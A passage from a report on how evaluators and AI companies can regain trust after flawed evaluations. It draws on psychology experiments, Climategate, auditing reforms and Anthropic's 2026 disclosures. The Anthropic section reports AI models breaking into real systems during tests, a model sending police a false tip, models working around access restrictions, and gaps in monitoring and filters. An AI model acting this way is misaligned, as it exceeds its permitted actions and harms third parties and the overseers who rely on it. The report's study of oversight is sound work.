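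*The Replicability Crisis and Public Trust in Psychological Science* (Anvari and Lakens, 2018), a larger experiment with 1,129 people, found that reading about proposed reforms lowered trust in future research. Only *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* (Methner et al., 2023) found a benefit. Its 390 participants watched a video about the crisis and its causes, and half saw a longer version that also explained the reforms.

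| Study | Size of the groups compared | Information about the crisis and reforms | Effect of adding the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingen and colleagues, three experiments | 91 to 100 people | 180 to 307 words | No gain in trust in psychologists |
| Anvari and Lakens | 277 and 285 people | 160 words | No gain, and less trust in future research |
| Methner and colleagues | 197 and 193 people | Video of about 11 minutes | Small gain in trust in researchers and current findings |

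### Why the reform studies disagree

Methner and colleagues suspected that earlier participants had learned too little. The short texts mostly described new habits of openness, while the video also showed journals, funders and universities changing their rules. A reader may reasonably trust a reform more when other institutions enforce it. But the video was also longer, differed in tone and had extra pictures, so the experiment cannot isolate what made the difference.

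Sample size may also explain part of the disagreement. The video raised trust in researchers from 5.0 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiments by Wingen and colleagues had roughly 95 people in each group, and with groups of that size a standard test would detect an effect that small only a little over 40% of the time. Their failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Anvari and Lakens had enough people to detect an effect of that size nearly nine times in ten, so their result needs a different explanation.

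Anvari and Lakens suggested that readers may have thought the reforms too weak, or that the text may have upset them by opening with failed replications when the other versions opened with the history of psychology. They also suggested that people may have been dismayed to learn that psychologists were not already following the reformed practices. This last explanation matters most for AI companies. A lab that announces "we now check every transcript for cheating" also tells customers that it did not do so when it produced the scores they relied on.

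The video had a similar effect on trust in old research. People who learned about the reforms rated their trust in pre-crisis findings at 3.7, compared with 4.4 among those who learned only about the crisis, but they trusted current findings more, at 5.3 compared with 5.0. This is close to how a careful reader should respond, because if researchers needed new safeguards, work done without them deserves less confidence. Trust in older work fell more than trust in newer work rose, so a company that judges an announcement by its average effect on trust might think the announcement had failed when it had helped readers distinguish more reliable work from less reliable work.

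Every group in the experiment heard about the crisis, so these ratings do not show that the reforms restored trust to its level before the crisis. Participants also rated past and current findings within minutes of each other, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two.

The results for the individual psychologist contradict those for the whole field less than they seem to. People who read about him already knew what the reforms were, and only his response varied, so refusing looked like a choice to keep worse habits. People who read about the whole field learned about its failures and remedies together, and they read about no comparable group of psychologists who refused the reforms. Like the individual, an AI company is a named party that can accept or reject a specific reform.

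### Whether visible openness raises trust

A company can also show openness without mentioning a scandal. In *Open Science and Public Trust in Science*, Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 members of the German public and ran an experiment with another 588. People generally trusted research more when scientists had made their materials, data and code available, although the experiment's results were less consistent than the survey's. The researchers also expected openness to reduce distrust of privately funded research, but they found no evidence that it did. This is discouraging for AI companies that hope to offset an obvious commercial interest by publishing more.

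In *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists Among Undergraduates, Scientists, and the Public?*, Schneider, Rosman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the badges that some journals print on papers that share data or materials affect trust in the papers' authors. Participants saw earned badges, badges marked as not earned, or no badges. Among 270 students and 250 scientists, earned badges raised trust and unearned ones lowered it. The 257 members of the public also trusted authors less when badges were marked as not earned, but earned badges gave no clear advantage over having none, so ordinary readers may not notice a lack of openness until it is pointed out.

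These experiments measured only how readers responded to signs of openness. Preregistration and shared data may be worth having because they improve the evidence, even if few members of the public notice them.

### What invented cases leave out

Most people never see the information that participants in these experiments had to read. Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) analysed a representative 2018 telephone survey of 1,008 Germans in *The "replication crisis" in the public eye*. More than 75% had not heard of failed replications in the field the interviewer mentioned. After hearing about them, 17.9% agreed that such failures show that science can't be trusted, and 80.4% agreed that errors and their correction are part of science.

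That reaction is much milder than the experiments would suggest, but the interviewers had introduced replication as a normal part of research and avoided the word "crisis". A hostile politician would not describe the failures so neutrally. Supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were more likely than others to see the failures as a reason to distrust science, so a disclosure that one audience treats as routine could make another more distrustful.

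Invented researchers also have no history, critics or competitors, and participants have nothing to lose by trusting them. In a real scandal, people see leaked documents and hear from angry customers as well as reading the company's statement, and they form their opinions over months. Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 of the 521 people who completed their first study because they could not correctly say whether the psychologist had criticised himself or planned reforms. That is sensible in an experiment, but people who misread a real company's statement still form opinions about the company.

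The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a statement can affect attentive readers, such as regulators and large customers, than of how much it would change national opinion.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

In three large disclosures between July and October 2026, Anthropic revealed weaknesses in how it tested or protected its models. None concerned a miscalculated score, but one overturned a safety rating the company had already published.

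| What went wrong | Who found it | Time until discovery | Time from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filters did not run on contractor platforms | Anthropic | About 11 months | About four months |
| Models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, in a review that followed a similar disclosure by OpenAI | About three months for the earliest case | At most a week |
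| A model sent police a false tip during a test | Anthropic | 72 days | 11 days |

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that could have revealed the problem. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) also dates the discovery to April.

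Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August, in its second risk report. It admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first report, in February, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind existed, which was the most useful admission for readers because they need to know how much else to doubt.

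Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything the contractors had written for signs of misuse. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors hired for red-teaming, which means trying to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

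The check was weakest for red-teaming, where a malicious contractor could most easily have disguised misuse as work. Anthropic acknowledged that such a contractor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its suppliers. The check covered a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts at misuse, a sample of that size would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

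The February rating was a serious but honest mistake if Anthropic first learned of the gap in April. If anyone responsible for the February report already knew about it, the rating was a false assurance. Nothing public suggests that anyone did, but outsiders have only the company's word for the date of discovery.

Most early coverage led with a different change, an increase in Anthropic's estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' wishes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) called the revised biological rating "quiet". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was grateful for alarming information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose" and thought moderately better of the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. This favourable reaction came from someone willing to read a 186-page report and cannot represent people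 who saw only a headline about bioweapon filters.

Anthropic disclosed the break-ins much faster, but it started looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and published three incidents on 30 July. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The office also complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

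Anthropic then extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced AI agents, and asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices. It also planned an independent review with METR.

In September, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the systems only because it had persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. That explanation would have made the model look better, so the company had a reputational reason to leave it untested. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic published this result and released the original transcript so that other researchers could examine it.

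On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, included a police tip form. The model submitted a made-up claim to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October according to the police, or 8 October according to Anthropic.

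Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the police department. The report also covered models that had exploited a software flaw and worked around access restrictions on outside websites. Anthropic said the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

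The claim that the false tip had minimal impact was accurate. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found the message marked as spam in their records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They were still angry, and in a statement they spoke of real victims and grieving families and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

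Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police on 7 October, Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 and spent the other nine reviewing it. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by several weeks, and a faster press office by nine days at most. Still, nine days is a long time to leave a police force unaware of a false statement in its files while finishing a technical review. A short warning on the first day of the review would have had little downside for Anthropic.

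Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that studies AI oversight, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification. That is a reasonable response to all three episodes, because readers who give Anthropic credit for what it revealed still have no way of knowing what it missed.

### The advantage of saying nothing

A company that discloses its failures gives critics material that a silent competitor does not. Anthropic said it had described its missing filters partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap, but The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Google avoided months of criticism by waiting to disclose a failure. Its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May 2026, and Google said nothing publicly until the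 Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny.

Careful readers would not assume that a silent lab has a clean record. Suppose six of ten labs have a gap like Anthropic's, and two of the six find and disclose it. Four of the eight silent labs then have the same gap, so a customer who leaves a lab that disclosed the gap for a silent one has an even chance of getting the same problem, still unrepaired.

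People don't seem to reliably treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and their partners guessed too high when they heard nothing. AI customers have an even harder task, since a silent lab may have nothing to report, may be hiding something or may not have looked.

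The objection is therefore right about the incentive, at least in the short run, but it leaves out how disclosure benefits others. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins that it had missed for months. The public gained from that disclosure whether or not OpenAI did. When disclosure hurts the company that makes it and much of the benefit goes to others, companies will probably disclose too rarely, and praise from a few expert readers is unlikely to change that. Requiring every lab to report the same kinds of failure would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

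### The first hours, week and quarter

In the first hours, the company should preserve the transcripts and code and record when it found the flaw, who found it and who already knew. Without that record, it may be unable to show later that the mistake was not deliberate. The reaction of the Philadelphia police suggests that it should also warn anyone directly affected before the technical review is complete. It should not insist that the result is sound while it is still checking. Readers gave lower ratings to the psychologist who claimed to have no doubts, and Kim and colleagues found that denial backfired when evidence of guilt emerged.

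Within the first week, the people responsible for the evaluation should publish a short account of what is wrong, which other results may share the flaw and what they do not yet know. Anthropic's July disclosure shows that a week can be enough even for serious incidents. Self-reported retractions drew a milder reaction, which is a reason to report the flaw before someone else does, although the findings cannot prove that self-reporting was the cause. If the flaw was a mistake, the account should include an apology. If someone hid a result, those responsible should admit it, even though the experiments suggest that they will lose more trust at first by doing so.

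By the end of the first quarter, the company should publish corrected results beside the old ones, as METR did with its time horizons, and explain in detail how each reform addresses the cause of the flaw. The experiment with the longer video suggests that a fuller explanation can help, but the company should still expect confidence in its older results to fall. It should also report which reforms it has put in place and let an outsider check, because readers in the experiments responded well to promised reforms without knowing whether they would be carried out.

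## Choosing institutional designs that restored credibility elsewhere

An organisation that lets an outsider check its reforms still has to choose the outsider and decide what powers to give them. Other fields have tried several arrangements after scandals. Some raised trust and some made the evidence more accurate, but few studies measured both. It is also hard to tell whether a reform restored trust, since trust may recover simply because people lose interest in the scandal.

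### The Climategate inquiries

The University of East Anglia responded to the leaked emails by commissioning two inquiries. Lord Oxburgh led one into the science of its Climatic Research Unit, and Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led the other into the scientists' conduct. A House of Commons committee held a separate hearing.

Russell's inquiry, the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review, reported in July 2010 and judged honesty and openness separately. It concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were "not in doubt", but found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". The unit had responded unhelpfully and defensively to reasonable requests for information, and there was evidence that someone might have deleted emails to keep them from being released if requested later. The review also found the graph behind "hide the decline"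 misleading because the scientists had not plainly stated that they cut one series short and spliced in other data.

Besides conducting interviews, Russell's team showed that anyone could download weather-station data from the original sources and calculate temperature trends independently. The trends persisted with different selections of stations, and with or without scientists' adjustments to the raw readings.

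The inquiries did not satisfy committed critics. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a campaign group, Montford complained that they were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and were too close to the people under investigation. The last complaint has some force, because the university had chosen who would lead both of its inquiries. But Russell was free to set his own terms, and he criticised the university's managers as well as the scientists.

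There is little evidence that the Climategate inquiries restored public trust. No poll isolated their effect. In June 2010, a month before the Russell inquiry reported, most Americans who remembered Climategate could no longer recall any details, so many people may have regained trust because they forgot the story.

### The climate panel's procedure for errors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, also faced a scandal that winter. Its 2007 report had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) reports that the error brought closer scrutiny of the panel's science. The UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked.

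The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) discloses that the UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's two sponsors, paid for the review through a $950,000 contract, and that governments also contributed. The council tried to protect its independence by inviting academies around the world to nominate reviewers and having 12 outside experts criticise the draft. It examined the panel's procedures and did not reassess the science.

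The InterAcademy Council called for clearer criteria for choosing authors, more consistent descriptions of uncertainty, a plan for responding quickly to crises and a strict conflict-of-interest policy. It also wanted the panel's leaders to serve for only one assessment. It concluded that the existing review process was thorough but that the panel could reduce errors by enforcing it better. Its reviewers still considered the panel's work a success overall, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council on its Review* (2010).

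The IPCC (2010) summarised the council's review as indicating that the panel could change its procedures on sources, uncertainty and review during its fifth assessment, but might need to discuss changes to management, communications and conflicts of interest at several meetings.

In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a formal procedure for handling alleged errors in its reports (IPCC, 2011). It covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote the report. Nobody can use it to add findings published after the report's cut-off date (IPCC, 2021), which keeps error correction separate from arguments about newer research.

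Outside critics could also use the procedure. Two months after its adoption, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) published a message from Nic Lewis, who had alleged an error in a chapter, in *IPCC’s new protocol for addressing possible errors*. One of the chapter's lead authors had told Lewis that the panel would handle his complaint under the new rules. The procedure has lasted, and the IPCC's *Errata* page lists corrections from 2022.

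None of this shows that later reports contain fewer errors or that the public trusts them more. A longer list of corrections could mean that authors are making more mistakes or that readers are finding more of them. The procedure's clearest benefit is that critics have somewhere to send complaints and the public can see what the panel corrected.

### A sceptic repeats the work

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised some climate research and took seriously the complaint that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated warming. In 2010 he helped found Berkeley Earth to reanalyse the temperature record. Its donors included a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch, who had also funded opponents of climate policy, so few people could accuse the project of being set up to confirm the official record.

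The team collected data from about 39,000 stations, far more than earlier groups had used, and developed a statistical method that could use short and broken records. In October 2011 it reported that average land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, closely matching the existing records. Poorly placed stations showed much the same warming as well-placed ones.

In July 2012 Muller called himself a "converted skeptic" in the *New York Times* and wrote that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had spent years documenting badly placed weather stations, did not change his mind. He had promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found, but when the results came out he objected to the period analysed and to the project's publicity before peer review. Curry, who had been on the team, declined to be an author of its 2012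 paper on the causes of warming.

Watts had agreed to accept the result without first agreeing on every detail of the method, so he could still object later. When critics and researchers settle the method in writing beforehand, it is harder for either side to do this.

Berkeley Earth provided strong evidence that the existing temperature records were accurate. Its effect on trust is much less clear, because no survey seems to have separated it from the effects of the inquiries, the weather or the passage of time. The project also depended on raw data that outsiders could obtain. To repeat a lab's biological weapons test, a sceptic would need the tasks, the grading rules and the version of the model without safeguards.

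### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test what happens when factories no longer choose or pay the auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The existing system had strict rules. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

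The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

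Late in the second year, the engineers also checked factories under the old system. The approximate percentages below are based on the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Engineers' readings within the legal limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had often reported readings just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A similar cluster of AI safety scores just below a danger threshold would be a good reason to rerun some of the tests.

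Both groups of factories went through the same two years, so time and fading attention cannot explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the explanation cannot be that the new system attracted more honest auditors.

Factories also polluted less once the reports were more accurate. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings under the old system reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

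The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were to threaten closure or cut off the factory's power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. An honest evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little if nobody acts on a bad result.

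The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or take a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient.

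Two years is also too short to know whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, some because the rules did not apply to them. Honest auditors cannot help if the worst offenders are among the factories that stay out of the system.

The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300. They did not measure whether local people trusted the new reports. The experiment is the best evidence in this section that institutional design can make reporting more accurate, but it does not show whether the public would notice.

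### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work, usually every three years. Then the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least every three years. Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and its quality controls, and the board publishes a report on each firm. If a firm fixes the faults in its quality controls within 12 months, the board keeps its criticism of them private, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

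Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured trust by what investors did with their money. When a company announces profits above or below analysts' forecasts, its share price should move further if investors believe the figures. In simplified form:

price change = a + b × earnings surprise

The price change covers the three days around the announcement and excludes market-wide movement. The number b, called the earnings response coefficient, measures how strongly investors react. It rises when they take the figures more seriously, whether the news is good or bad.

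The researchers compared US companies with foreign companies listed on US exchanges, whose auditors the board had not yet inspected. Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price of the US companies by about 3.7%. Afterwards, it moved the price by about 4.4%, an increase of nearly 20% after allowing for changes among the foreign companies. The effect was unclear after the first, limited inspections and stronger after the full ones.

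The board inspected smaller audit firms in batches over three years, so the researchers could also compare firms it had already inspected with firms still waiting. The response to earnings rose by about 28%. This result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies.

Investors might have regained confidence as the scandals faded, even without the inspections. The comparison with foreign companies only partly rules this out, since the worst scandals were American and US companies may have had more trust to regain. But the two groups showed no sign of diverging before the inspections. Former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had especially strong reasons to reassure investors, but they showed no larger increase than other companies.

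Other parts of the 2002 law could also have raised confidence, such as the requirement that auditors assess companies' internal financial controls. However, the response to earnings rose at least as much among smaller companies exempt from this rule. Gipper and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a joint effect of the inspections and the other reforms. The paper discloses that two of its three authors had held research or advisory positions at the PCAOB, but the board did not fund the study.

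The study measured whether investors believed company accounts, not whether the accounts had become more accurate. Gipper and colleagues cite other research that found better audits after inspections, so the extra trust was probably at least partly justified. A similar study of AI could examine whether customers and insurers respond more strongly to a lab's safety results once outsiders inspect its evaluators. If inspection makes the results more credible, a bad result should lose the lab more business than before.

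### When inspectors find fewer faults

A checker can also lose its independence years after it has proved useful. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) raises this possibility about the PCAOB. The board found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

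According to the blog post, there is about a 1 in 14,000 chance that the latest fall was due to luck. But the fall could reflect gentler inspections rather than better audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB had published a study of the improvement in the previous year's results, but not of this much larger one.

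Audit firms can challenge draft findings, and the law keeps those challenges confidential. The post suggests that the firms persuaded the board to drop some findings, but presents this as speculation. Companies' audit committees could find out more by asking their auditors for the draft reports.

Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would help settle the question. If a separate team inspected a random sample of the same audits and also found problems in about 8%, the audits had probably improved. If it found problems in 20%, the inspectors had probably become more lenient. Readers will face the same question if an AI evaluator starts reporting far fewer problems just after a change in its funding or leadership.

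### Moving food safety away from the farming ministry

Until 2000, the UK's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting people from unsafe food. During the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, ministers repeatedly assured the public that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in people.

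In April 2000, responsibility for food safety moved to a new Food Standards Agency that did not also have to promote farming. The agency answers to Parliament through health ministers, can publish its advice to the government and holds its board meetings in public.

In the agency's own surveys in the early 2020s, about three-quarters of respondents who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. That figure leaves out people who knew nothing about it, and there is no directly comparable figure for the old ministry before the crisis.

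The danger was also receding when the agency opened. Confirmed BSE cases in British cattle had fallen from more than 37,000 in 1992 to fewer than 1,500 in 2000. Deaths from the human disease peaked in 2000, at 28, and then declined. Any new agency would have looked better in those conditions, and because the whole country changed regulator at once, no group remained under the old system for comparison. The surveys are therefore only weak evidence that the reform worked.

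A later government can also undo part of such a separation. In 2010 ministers moved nutrition policy in England and some of the agency's food labelling work back into government departments.

### Why a new nuclear regulator was not enough in Japan

Japan made a similar reform after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011, but it was less successful in gaining public trust. Its nuclear safety agency had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. That September, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry.

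The new authority introduced tougher rules in 2013 and required reactors to meet them before restarting. For about a decade, polls still generally found more opposition to restarts than support. In 2016 a court ordered the shutdown of two reactors at Takahama that the authority had approved, but a higher court reversed the order a year later.

An *Asahi Shimbun* poll in February 2023 was the newspaper's first since the disaster to find a majority in favour of restarting reactors. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the change may have had little to do with the regulator. These polls also measure trust only indirectly, because someone could consider the regulator competent and still not want a reactor in an earthquake zone.

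Several differences may explain why the British agency had an easier start. Cases of BSE were falling quickly, whereas the evacuation and clean-up around Fukushima went on for years. The Japanese authority also took many of its staff from the discredited agency, which made it harder to present as a fresh start. Still, a regulator can become more trustworthy long before most people trust it, and the Japanese authority has shown some independence. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the new rules.

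### Matching the design to the flaw

An organisation that has made an honest mistake, as METR did with its time horizons, mainly needs a public procedure for corrections. Creating a new regulator would be slow and do little to correct an error in a formula. If critics doubt a particular result, letting one of them repeat the test is more convincing than an inquiry into the character of the people who ran it.

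An inquiry can expose hidden interests and selective reporting without removing the reasons for them, so these problems need a different remedy. The Gujarat experiment suggests changing who chooses and pays the evaluator, and checking the evaluator's work. Inspection is more valuable when many labs rely on the same few evaluators. A separate public body makes most sense when the department responsible for safety also wants the industry to grow.

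| Design | What happened to accuracy and trust | Strength of evidence that the design was responsible | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and new procedures (Climategate and the IPCC) | Exposed poor openness and created a lasting route for corrections; effect on trust unknown | Weak; no comparison group, and public attention was fading | Investigators whom the accused did not choose, access to the original data, and published corrections |
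| Repetition by a sceptic (Berkeley Earth) | Confirmed the temperature record; persuaded Muller but not Watts | Strong for the accuracy of the record; weak for public trust | Available data and a method that critics accept beforehand |
| Random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy pay (Gujarat) | Cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and reduced pollution; public trust not measured | Strong; a randomised experiment, though only over two years | Independent repeat checks, compulsory participation and a regulator that acts on bad results |
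| Public inspection of auditors (PCAOB) | Investors responded nearly 20% more strongly to earnings news; accuracy not measured in the same study | Moderate; good comparison groups, but other reforms came at about the same time | Secure funding, independent appointments and some outside check on the inspectors |
| New body separate from the industry's sponsor (UK food safety and Japanese nuclear power) | High trust in the British agency; continued public resistance to restarts in Japan | Weak; no comparison group, and the danger was already receding in Britain | Real independence from the old regulator, decisions made in public, and time |

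## Setting up independent checks on AI companies' claims

AI companies already let outsiders check some of their safety claims, but mostly on terms that the companies set. How much readers can rely on a favourable review depends on those terms. An evaluator who reads only a draft and needs permission to publish may honestly report no serious problems when one with freer access would have found several.

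### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

A company that picks its own evaluator can find one with the right skills and start work within weeks. The choice of evaluator matters because few people can judge whether a model could speed up AI research or help someone make a pathogen. But companies have a reason to avoid evaluators known for harsh findings, which puts pressure on evaluators who want more work to be lenient. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning evaluators at random from an approved list, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

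For now, AI companies choose their own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

One argument for making AI companies pay for their own evaluations is that they create the risk and can afford thorough work. A levy on all AI companies would raise the same money without tying any evaluator to one client, but a government would have to set it up. Charitable funding is quicker to arrange, though donors can have interests of their own. Readers need to know who paid for an evaluation, as the dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed.

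METR takes no cash from the AI companies it evaluates, but AI companies give it free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers to process. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR receives tokens, which are worth money, and shares a building with some AI company staff. It has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges traces ten million dollars of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and several of its findings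 cannot have been welcome at Anthropic, but it is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone without those ties.

### What the evaluator sees and what it can publish

Narrow access costs less and exposes fewer secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Deep access lets an evaluator look for what the company left out. Without it, the evaluator can test the company's reasoning but has to accept most of its facts.

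METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release was closer to the narrow kind. METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In October, Anthropic announced much deeper access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

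Companies also differ in how much control they keep over publication. A company that can veto an evaluator's review will probably share more, since it can stop the release of confidential information that the evaluator did not recognise as confidential. But the public never learns about the reviews it blocks. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten safety reports and finds serious fault with four, and the companies block three of those four reviews. The public sees seven reviews, six of them favourable, and concludes that 86% of the reports are sound when the true figure is 60%.

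A compromise is to let the company remove secrets from a report but not block its publication. Anthropic has been moving towards this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October under terms that let Anthropic veto it, although Anthropic neither did so nor removed anything. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic's new arrangement with METR and expected later reviews to have different terms. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the new arrangement lets Anthropic require redactions to METR's risk analyses but not veto them.

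Someone then has to decide how to disclose the redactions. A company may prefer not to mention them, because even the position and length of a gap can reveal a secret. But marking each redaction and giving the reason for it lets readers see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. It also helps if the evaluator, who has seen the missing text, can say whether the stated reason is true.

### What METR's early reviews changed

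METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's full report, an internal critique of it and some of the underlying data.

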